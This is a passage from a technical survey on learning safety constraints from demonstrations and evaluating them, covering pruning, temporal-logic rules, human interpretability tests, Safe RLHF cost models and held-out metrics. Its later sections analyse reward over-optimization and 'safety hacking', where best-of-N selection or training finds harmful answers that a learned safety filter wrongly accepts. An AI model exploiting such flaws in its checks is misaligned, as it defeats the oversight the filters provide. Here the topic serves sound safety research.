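| $x<0.1$ | Dropped |
| $x>0.9$ | Dropped |
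| $0.1<x<0.7$ and $y<0.1$ | Dropped |
| $0.1<x<0.7$ and $y>0.3$ | Kept |
| $0.7<x<0.9$ and $y<0.1$ | Dropped |
| $0.7<x<0.9$ and $y>0.9$ | Dropped |

(The paper describes the permitted region as convex, but here it is L-shaped. A convex region containing both boxes would permit the direct route through the hazard.)

To shorten the formula, the method counts how often the learning agent violates each clause. It drops clause $k$ if

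$$\frac{\text{times clause } k \text{ was true}}{\text{times the program evaluated clause } k}$$

is below a threshold, which was 0.001 for the formulas printed in the paper's appendix. As in the two-bridge example, the clauses worth keeping are those that forbid rewarding behaviour. If the agent hardly ever enters a region, the clause that forbids it probably isn't a real constraint.

Pruning reduces the formula from 14 comparisons to 3. If the room is a square with sides of length 1, the full formula forbids 72% of it and the pruned formula forbids 42%, so they agree on 70% of the room.

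### What pruning can lose

The agent's violations depend on the reward of the task it is learning. On the way to (0.9, 0.9), it has no reason to visit the left edge of the room, so pruning removes the clause $x<0.1$. If there is a staircase along that edge, a robot that reuses the pruned constraint with a new goal at (0.05, 0.9) may fall. The full formula would prevent the fall, but it would also make the goal unreachable if the edge were harmless. The demonstrations can't show which version is right, so anyone who plans to reuse a constraint should keep the dropped clauses and mark them as untested.

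The ratio also depends on the length of training. If an agent violates a clause 5,000 times in its first million steps and then learns to obey it, the ratio is 0.5% after those million steps. After ten million steps it is 0.05%, and the method drops a clause that was effective.

Pruning also happens after training, so the agent learned under the full formula. Someone who reads the pruned formula may expect the agent to use parts of the room that it learned to avoid. Retraining the agent under the pruned formula and comparing its reward and true cost with the original agent's would show whether the difference matters.

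The method in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025) learns rules for arranging objects in a box, such as "all cans are east of the oranges", and prunes clauses without using a reward. It keeps a clause only if the probability that random placement would satisfy it in every demonstration is below 5%. If a randomly placed can satisfies the rule half the time, the probability that all the cans satisfy it in three demonstrations with two cans each is $0.5^6$, or 1.6%, so the clause stays.

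With 1,000 candidate clauses, up to 50 could pass this test by luck. The test would also work less well for navigation, because an expert heading for a goal doesn't move at random. Clauses that only describe the expert's route would pass.

### Short rules and accuracy

On harder tasks, Baert and colleagues' formulas are long even after pruning. The formula for the Point robot's Goal task has at least 18 clauses, most of which combine readings from several of the robot's 16 hazard sensors. A reading of 1 means that the robot is in a hazard, so the true rule is just that no sensor may read 1.

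The formula learned from recordings of German motorway traffic has about 16 clauses and 75 comparisons, but reading it still exposed a questionable rule. When the nearest car behind in the left lane is far away, the last clause forbids a large gap to the car ahead in that lane, which pushes the agent to move left. Baert and colleagues concede that this may not be desirable. Another clause forbids driving below 20.67 m/s (about 74 km/h), presumably because the recordings included no traffic jams, so a car that slows down for one violates the constraint.

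A shallower tree would give a shorter formula, but it would also change what the constraint forbids. Baert and colleagues varied the tree's depth on the task where the Car pushes a box. They explain that deeper trees fit the expert's behaviour more tightly, which tends to lower the cost but can lower the reward by forbidding safe behaviour that the expert didn't show. So a formula may be short and easy to read because it omits hazards, and a longer one may mostly describe the expert's habits. They chose the best depth for each environment, which someone without the true cost couldn't do in the same way.

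Learned rewards involve a similar trade-off between readability and performance. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that representing rewards as decision trees or logical rules can reduce a method's performance, and instead uses example trajectories to explain an existing reward model.

### Rules about order and time

A box constraint can specify where a robot may go but not when. *ILCL*, published in July 2025, learns constraints in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One of its tasks requires a robot to avoid blue regions until it has reached a green one. A cost that depends only on the robot's current position can't express this, because the same blue spot is forbidden before the robot reaches green and allowed afterwards. To train a policy, the method adds the robot's progress through the formula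 to the state.

The learner searches for formulas with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. A candidate's score $F$ is the share of earlier policies' trajectories that it rejects, or zero if it rejects even one demonstration. A single bad demonstration can therefore rule out the true constraint. To favour short formulas, the method subtracts a penalty:

$$F-\zeta\,\bar F\,(n-2)^2,$$

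where $n$ is the number of operators and comparisons, $\bar F$ is the average score of the candidates and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\zeta=0.01$ and $\bar F=0.5$, the penalty is 0.02 for a formula of size 4 and 0.32 for one of size 10. The longer formula must reject another 30% of the trajectories to win.

The table shows how often trajectories that obeyed an example of a learned formula still broke the true one.

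| Task | True constraint | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 1.3% |
| Navigation 2 | Visit red, then green, then blue | 18.5% |
| Wiping | Press firmly between two points and stay off the surface elsewhere | 0% |
| Peg insertion | Keep the peg against the hole once it tilts, and against the gripper's jaw until it is in | 11.2% |

The second navigation task shows how little a reader might learn from the formula. The true constraint is "eventually red, and after that eventually green, and after that eventually blue". The learned one is "(eventually blue, until green), until red". These mean nearly the same thing, though few people would see that at a glance. The distance limits for counting a visit also match to within about 3%. Yet nearly a fifth of the trajectories that obeyed the learned formula broke the true one. One possible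 reason is that the agent saves time by only touching the edge of each region. For example, an agent that comes within 0.0605 of red has visited it under the learned limit of 0.061, but not under the true limit of 0.06.

Violation rates were higher when trained policies didn't always obey the learned formula. In the training environments, the method had the lowest violation rate on all four tasks, and its highest rate was 32.5%, on the first navigation task. The researchers then trained new policies in unseen environments, such as larger rooms or holes tilted by up to 90° instead of 10°, and the method again had the lowest rates. The competing methods had rates above 85.9% on every task except wiping, where one had a modest rate but often got stuck at the start. Most of these methods learn costs for single states and actions, so they were unlikely to learn rules about order.

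On peg insertion, however, the method's own violation rate in new environments was 63.3%. The paper attributes this partly to training with a Lagrangian method, which lets the policy accept some violations in exchange for reward, and partly to counting an episode as a violation if the peg loses contact for even one step. The violations were small on average. The 11.2% in the table comes from one example formula, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the policies caused more of the violations than the learned formulas did.

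The method also worked on a real robot arm, which inserted a peg into holes at three new angles. The researchers didn't test whether people could understand the formulas.

### Earlier work on learned rewards

Researchers tried to inspect learned reward functions before they turned to constraints. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In one grid-world, an agent earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal square. The network received images from before and after each move, but the map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the image from after the move. The researchers guessed that the network gave a reward whenever no goal was visible. They confirmed this by removing the goal from images, which produced a reward close to 1 even though the agent hadn't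 reached anything.

This was an error, but it didn't predict how an agent would behave. In a world with two goals, the network's outputs were badly wrong, yet a policy trained on them earned almost the same true return as one trained on the true reward. The error would matter if the agent could make the goals disappear. Similarly, a person who finds a flaw in a learned cost function may have to train a policy to find out whether the flaw is dangerous.

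*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) simplified rewards before plotting them. It used potential shaping to find an equivalent reward that was zero in as many places as possible or changed as smoothly as possible. This recovered simple rewards that Jenner and Gleave had obscured with shaping, but rewards learned from demonstrations or preferences stayed noisy. They judged the results by looking at the plots themselves. For a learned cost, the plot would also have to show the adjusted budget. The method wouldn't suit hard constraints, because shaping can give a safe state a non-zero cost.

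### Tests with people

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) provide the best evidence on whether people can check logical constraints. They showed 62 people a map of a capture-the-flag game and a temporal-logic constraint on the player's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the constraint would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could obey it.

Participants correctly judged whether a constraint was valid 45% of the time on average. Half of the constraints were valid, so approving every one would have scored about 50%. Participants approved most of the valid constraints, but also most of those that allowed a loss, which is the error that matters most for safety. People who knew formal logic did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

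Each constraint appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Translating a learned formula into English, or learning a tree instead, may therefore help less than it seems to. The tested formulas had 17 to 49 symbols, while Baert and colleagues' motorway formula has about 75 comparisons.

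The 45% doesn't measure how well engineers would check a learned constraint, because the participants were new to the game and had to judge whether the player would succeed as well as whether it would stay safe. The researchers also wrote the constraints themselves instead of learning them from demonstrations.

People did better on easier questions in other studies. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used an interface to write temporal-logic queries about an agent's behaviour. They did well at writing and interpreting the queries, but some ignored the parts that constrained the agent's path. Describing one kind of behaviour is also easier than checking everything a constraint permits. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a multi-year study, looked for misunderstandings of temporal logic among people trained in it. Siu and colleagues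 reanalysed its data on how well people judged whether a single trajectory satisfied a formula. Accuracy was higher than in their own experiment, but people again found it harder to recognise a mismatch than a match.

Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people. In a study by Cuellar and colleagues, learned rules captured what participants intended better than the rules participants wrote themselves. The study tested whether the rules were right, but a correct rule can still be hard to read. No published study up to late 2026 appears to have tested whether people can predict an agent's behaviour from a constraint learned by ICRL, or find errors in one. Claims that these constraints are interpretable mostly rest on the form of the model.

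Existing tests of how well people understand policies and rewards could be adapted to constraints. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) counts how many questions people answer correctly about what a team of agents will do next, and its explanations raised that number. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) lists tests such as asking people to pick an agent's best trajectory, but finds no comprehensive way to assess understanding. For constraints, researchers could show people a learned rule and several trajectories, then ask which trajectories the rule permits.

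People may also be able to correct a constraint without reading all of it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, such as a coffee cup's distance from a laptop. This could mean that the person doesn't care about the laptop or that they were concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than after watching the robot or receiving no guidance. The robot was learning a reward, but the same ambiguity affects constraints.

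*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) calls temporal logic interpretable but says that non-experts often make mistakes when writing it. Its learner finds a sequence of events that one candidate formula allows and another forbids, such as a robot picking up a second object before delivering the first, and asks the user whether it is acceptable. The user judges only one concrete case at a time, but the questions never cover a hazard that all the candidate formulas miss.

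## Evaluation when the true constraint is unknown

Most of the metrics described so far require the true constraint, which real drivers, doctors and chatbot users don't supply. A hospital could provide years of prescriptions, for example, but nobody could compare a learned dose limit with the limits its doctors had in mind.

### What the highway task shows about human drivers

The highway task in Liu and colleagues' benchmark uses recordings of traffic on German motorways, cut into 3,041 scenes of fewer than 1,000 time steps each. The simulator picks a scene at random, gives the agent control of one car and moves the other cars along their recorded paths. The agent observes only part of the scene, through 76 measurements such as its speed and its distance to nearby cars.

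The demonstrations in this driving task come from an artificial driver that the researchers trained to obey their own speed or distance rule, and only the surrounding traffic is human. This is easy to miss because Liu and colleagues describe the task's objective in their survey as finding out whether an agent can infer the constraints that human drivers follow.

A good score therefore shows that a method can recover a fixed threshold in realistic traffic with incomplete information, but not that it would work on people, whose rules depend on the situation. Drivers keep further from trucks, for example, and slow down on crowded roads. A driver who always leaves a two-second gap leaves 20 m at 10 m/s and 60 m at 30 m/s. A learner that can represent only one fixed distance might pass the benchmark but would be wrong about this driver at almost every speed.

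The artificial driver also maximizes a reward that the learner knows. A real driver may leave a large gap for safety, for comfort or because they are in no hurry, and the learner would have to tell these reasons apart.

An experimenter could learn a constraint from the recorded drivers instead, but would then need a substitute for the true constraint when scoring it.

### False alarms on held-out behaviour

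The simplest substitute is to set aside some of the expert data, learn from the rest and count how often the learned constraint forbids what the experts did. If $\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}$ contains the held-out steps and $k$ is the cost above which a step counts as forbidden, the false alarm rate is

$$\mathrm{FA}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}}\mathbb{1}[\hat c(s,a)>k].$$

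The experimenter should hold out all the trips of some drivers, because neighbouring steps from one trip are nearly identical and splitting them between the training and test sets would make the test too easy. For a soft constraint, a single high-cost step isn't an error, so the experimenter should instead compare the average learned cost of the held-out trips with the budget.

The rate depends on how varied the held-out behaviour is. In the earlier 100-cell grid, the expert visited 20 cells and 10 others were dangerous. Suppose a second expert heads for a new goal and passes safely through 20 cells, 12 of which the first expert never visited. Calculating the last column also requires knowing where the dangerous cells are.

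| Learned constraint | False alarms, same route | False alarms, new goal | Dangerous cells found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Smallest that explains the route | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Forbids everything undemonstrated | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Held-out trips along the same route can't distinguish the three constraints. The trip to the new goal shows that one is too restrictive, but the constraint that forbids nothing still gets a perfect score.

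Records of safe behaviour alone can't show that a learned constraint misses a danger, no matter how many records there are. Suppose doctors have safely prescribed up to 40 mg of a drug, and the true limit is 60 mg. A learned limit of 30 mg causes false alarms on these records, while learned limits of 40, 60 and 200 mg cause none. The records can't show that 200 mg is too high, because they would be the same if the drug only became dangerous at that dose. Finding a missed danger takes other information, such as an overdose, a pharmacist's judgement or a reason to think that the doctors would have prescribed more if they could.

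Real experts also make mistakes. If 3% of recorded trips break the drivers' own rules, a perfect constraint would flag those trips, so a constraint that flags none would be too lenient.

### Likelihood of held-out demonstrations

Likelihood-based evaluation relies on outside information about the expert. It assumes that the expert sought reward but gave some up to satisfy the constraint. An experimenter can use Scobee and Sastry's formula to calculate how probable each candidate constraint makes the held-out demonstrations. These probabilities are reliable only to the extent that the model of the expert is accurate.

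If the expert chooses the best route more consistently than the model assumes, a constraint that also forbids harmless alternatives, such as the detour in the two-bridge example, has a higher likelihood than one that leaves them open. A single held-out trip along the detour would reverse this ranking, because the stricter constraint gives that trip zero probability.

Likelihood is also a weak test for dangers on low-reward routes. Suppose the two-bridge world also has a route with a total reward of −6 that leads past an open pit. With the lower bridge already closed, forbidding this route raises the log-likelihood of a hundred trips over the upper bridge by only 0.08. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* describes the same pattern in grid-worlds, where forbidding an unvisited state changes the likelihood a great deal if the state is on one of the best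 paths but hardly at all if it is at the edge of the map.

The paper also reports likelihood alongside scores against the true constraint. The researchers mixed trips by two kinds of traveller, one who preferred grass and one who preferred rocks, and fitted models that assumed either one or two kinds of preference. Over 50 repetitions, the average log-likelihood per trip was −203.73 for the one-preference model and −203.70 for the two-preference model, an increase the paper reports as statistically significant. Recall rose from 0.935 to 0.955 and precision from 0.857 to 0.869, although the standard deviations between repetitions were over 0.1.

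This is weak support for using likelihood to choose a constraint. The better model described what the travellers wanted more accurately, which can raise the likelihood even if the constraint stays the same. The likelihoods also appear to have been computed on the trips used for fitting. About 13% of the states that the better model forbade were safe. In a 6 × 6 example, the method found the water that both travellers had to avoid but also forbade several ordinary tiles that neither had visited.

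### Human safety labels

People can label behaviour as safe or unsafe even when they cannot state a rule. Evaluators can compare a learned constraint with these labels to find false alarms and, if the examples include dangerous behaviour, missed dangers. Dangerous examples can come from simulation or recordings of near misses, so collecting them does not require putting anyone at risk.

The instructions to raters have to specify whether the label "unsafe" describes the failure set or the backward reachable tube. Otherwise, some raters would call a car safe until it hits the wall, and others would call it unsafe once it can no longer stop in time.

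Labels also contain mistakes. If a share $a$ of the constraint's judgements are correct and a share $e$ of the labels are wrong, independently of each other, the expected agreement is

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e.$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect constraint would match 90% of them and a 95% accurate one would match 86%. The second figure assumes that the constraint's mistakes are independent of the raters' mistakes, which isn't true if the constraint was learned from the same raters' labels. It may then miss the same dangers they do, which would make its score too high.

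### Collisions and other outcomes

An experimenter can also let the trained policy drive and count collisions, which requires no knowledge of the drivers' rules. In the highway task, Liu and colleagues found that the methods most noticeably failed to prevent collisions under the distance rule, the rule one would expect to help most. A score against an imposed limit can therefore fail to reflect the harm the limit is meant to prevent.

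Serious accidents are rare, so it takes about 30,000 trips without a crash to show with 95% confidence that a policy crashes on fewer than one trip in 10,000. Near misses are more common, but somebody has to define them, and a definition such as "any moment when a crash is less than two seconds away" amounts to a constraint written by hand.

A car's collision record doesn't prove that a learned constraint is right or wrong. Collisions also depend on the training algorithm and on other road users, and a car can follow too closely for years without hitting anything.

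### Learning what counts as a harmful answer

Developers of language models have a similar problem. Nobody has a formula for harmful text, but people can judge examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a training algorithm tunes the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward.

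Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a learned cost in *Safe RLHF*. The prompt $x$ is the state and the whole answer $y$ is the action, so each episode lasts one step. Annotators label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, ranking them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For example, a detailed reply to a question about committing a crime can be ranked as both the more helpful and the more harmful of the two.

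The comparisons and labels train a cost model $C(y,x)$. For a pair in which people judged $y_w$ more harmful than $y_l$, the model minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w,x)-C(y_l,x)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w,x)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l,x)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function and $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term comes from the comparison and pushes the more harmful answer's cost above the other's. The label terms push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it.

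Suppose an unsafe answer has a cost of 3 and a safe one has a cost of −1. Adding 5 to both leaves the comparison term unchanged, because the difference is still 4. But the safe answer now has a cost of 4, which the model classifies as unsafe, so only the labels fix the zero point.

Dai and colleagues report two accuracies on test data. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the answer people judged more harmful has the higher cost. Classification accuracy is the share of answers whose cost has the correct sign. The researchers repeated the process three times, collecting new data in each round, and trained a "unified" model on balanced data from all three rounds.

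| Cost model | Ranking accuracy | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| Round 2 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| Round 3 | 74.2% | 85.9% |
| Unified | 70.4% | 85.8% |

Random guessing would get 50% of the rankings right. For classification, the accuracy of guessing depends on the share of safe answers in each test set, so classification accuracy isn't directly comparable across rounds. The drop after the first round may be partly due to harder prompts, because from the second round on, researchers searched for prompts that produced harmful answers.

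The accuracies also need to be compared with how often the crowdworkers who labelled the data agreed with each other, which was 66.5% of the time for safety. Agreement was only 61.7% when the researchers asked for a single overall preference instead of separate judgements, which supports keeping the judgements separate. But a cost model can't be much more reliable than the labels people use to check it.

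### Why the zero point matters

A reward model needs only to rank answers, but a constraint also needs to know how much harm is too much. Dai and colleagues first state the constraint as $C(y,x)\le 0$ for every answer. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they train with a constraint on the average,

$$\mathbb{E}[C(y,x)]+d\le 0,$$

where $d$ is an adjustable margin (here it is added to the cost, so a larger $d$ is stricter). If the cost model's zero point is 2 too low, every answer looks safer by 2, and a language model with a correct average cost of 1 passes with room to spare.

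These costs can be negative, unlike ordinary safety costs, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. If 80 answers have a cost of −2 and 20 have a cost of 6, the average is −0.4. The language model then passes with $d=0$, even though a fifth of its answers are harmful, but fails with $d=1$. Evaluations should therefore report the average cost together with the share of answers with costs above zero.

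The zero point also controls training, because the Lagrangian method adjusts the weight on cost according to whether the constraint holds. Without a meaningful zero, the researchers would have to fix the weight in advance. They tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight. Using the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost reduced harm much less, so the comparisons contributed something beyond the labels.

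### Judging the tuned model

Dai and colleagues tuned Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and judged the resulting versions in three ways. The quickest was to score new answers with the unified reward and cost models. These models weren't used directly to train the language model, but they were trained on data collected in the same way as the data for the models that were, so they may share those models' mistakes.

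The second was to have people and GPT-4 compare answers from different versions of the model, then compute Elo ratings from the results. In the human comparisons, three rounds of tuning raised the rating by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. GPT-4's comparisons gave gains of 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

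Finally, crowdworkers labelled answers to a set of test prompts. The share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This is the most direct evidence of the three, since people judged what the tuned model wrote. The result still depends on the prompts, some of which came from the same search for weaknesses that supplied training data, and it covers only single questions and answers. A model that refused every request might get close to 0%, so the helpfulness ratings are needed too.

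### Later cost models

Several later methods change how training uses the learned cost. HC-RLHF, from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), replaces the limit on average cost with a requirement that should hold with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text and adjusts the weight on cost using a moving average of the cost model's outputs.

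*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two more methods. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates an answer.

None of these changes corrects a faulty cost model. HC-RLHF's experiments plot each answer's reward and cost using the researchers' own trained models, with zero as the threshold for harm. If the cost model gives a kind of harmful answer a cost of −1, more samples will only increase confidence that such answers are safe. *BeaverTails* (2023) similarly uses lower scores from a fixed cost model as evidence that tuning made a language model less harmful. A fall in learned cost shows that the training worked as intended, but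 people still have to check whether the answers are harmful.

Errors in the zero point would be more serious for a robot controlled by a vision-language model, because its costs add up over many steps. If a cost model overestimates every step by 0.1, a harmless task of 300 steps has a learned cost of 30 and exceeds a budget of 25. An underestimate of the same size could hide 30 violations that cost 1 each over the same number of steps. Classification accuracy on single images might not reveal either problem, so an evaluator should also compare total costs with human judgements of complete tasks.

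Liu and colleagues suggest in their survey that constraints for language models could be inferred directly from observed data, without human preferences. This would save labelling, but if the data contained only safe answers, the evaluator would have no unsafe ones to test the constraint on, as with the hospital that had only safe prescriptions.

### Low error and high regret

All the accuracies above describe a fixed set of examples, but training changes the behaviour that the cost model has to evaluate. A policy trained to maximise reward within a learned limit moves away from behaviour whose cost the model overestimates and towards rewarding behaviour whose cost it underestimates. Even if both errors are equally common in the test data, the errors the policy encounters will mostly be underestimates.

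Researchers have studied the effects of optimizing an imperfect objective mainly for rewards rather than constraints. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that in many environments, optimizing an imperfect reward beyond some point lowers the true reward, and proposes a rule for stopping early. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found that learned rewards can fail when reused to train new policies from scratch. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), over-optimizing a reward model can make a language model produce repetitive or long-winded text that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

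*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) analyses mathematically how a reward model's error relates to regret, which is how much true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible one. A reward model can have low error on its data and still produce a policy with high regret, mainly because optimization shifts the policy away from the situations in the data. The paper proves that a low enough expected test error does guarantee low regret, even in the worst case.

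A short calculation for costs (not taken from their paper) shows how low "low enough" can be. Let $D(x)$ be the share of the data in situation $x$, and $\pi(x)$ the share of the policy's behaviour there. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\hat c-c|\ \le\ \max_x\frac{\pi(x)}{D(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{D}|\hat c-c|.$$

Suppose true costs are 0 or 1 and the learned cost model is right about 99% of the data. The other 1% are harmful answers to which it assigns a cost of 0. If those answers also earn the most reward, the best policy under the learned cost produces only them, and the model's average error rises from 0.01 on the data to 1 on the policy's answers.

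If every situation made up at least a thousandth of the data, an average error below 0.0001 would guarantee that no single cost was wrong by more than 0.1. But a language model can produce far more than a thousand different answers, so no realistic test set could provide this guarantee.

### Safety hacking

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested what happens when a learned constraint is imperfect. They studied a simple optimization method that requires no training. A language model writes $N$ answers to a prompt, a learned safety filter rejects some of them, and a reward model picks the best of the rest. Safety hacking occurs when the chosen answer passes the filter but is unsafe.

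In their simplest example, a share $\varepsilon$ of answers are unsafe, pass the filter and have the highest learned reward. The probability of choosing one is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, this probability rises from 1% with one answer to 63% with 100 and 99% with 500, even though the filter's accuracy stays the same. In a less extreme simulation, where unsafe answers that passed the filter had more variable reward scores, the rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3% with one answer to 99.96% with 8,192.

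The effect was much smaller with real language models. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of 714 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3 and ranked them with the reward model that Dai and colleagues released. A separate classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, determined which answers counted as unsafe.

| Reward model | Unsafe choices, $N=1$ | Unsafe choices, $N=256$ | No safe answer passed the filter | Unsafe answer outranked a safe one |
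|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver (Dai and colleagues) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The last two columns divide the unsafe choices at $N=256$ by cause and don't add up exactly because of rounding. Choosing from more answers made the result less safe with Beaver but safer with Skywork. The answers and the filter were identical, so the difference came entirely from how the reward models ranked the answers that passed. A safety filter's error rate therefore isn't enough to predict how often the whole system will produce something unsafe.

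Wachi and colleagues also tried a method that limits how strongly selection can favour any one answer. They prove a bound on safety hacking that doesn't grow with $N$, but the method can't remove unsafe answers that have passed the filter. With Skywork at $N=256$, it chose unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, more often than picking the highest-reward answer did.

The HarmBench classifier can be wrong too, so these percentages aren't exact rates of harm. The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, because it only selects among answers that an unchanged model wrote. Reinforcement learning changes the model and can make previously rare answers common, which could amplify a cost model's mistakes further.

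Collecting new labels during training addresses the problem more directly. Dai and colleagues did this between rounds, labelling answers from the latest version of the language model and training new cost models on them. At several stages of optimization, an evaluator can likewise ask people to label a random sample of the answers that the cost model accepts. If they find 8 harmful answers in 400 before tuning and 30 in 400 afterwards, tuning has pushed the policy toward harmful answers that the cost model wrongly accepts, even if the cost model's accuracy on the original test set hasn't changed.
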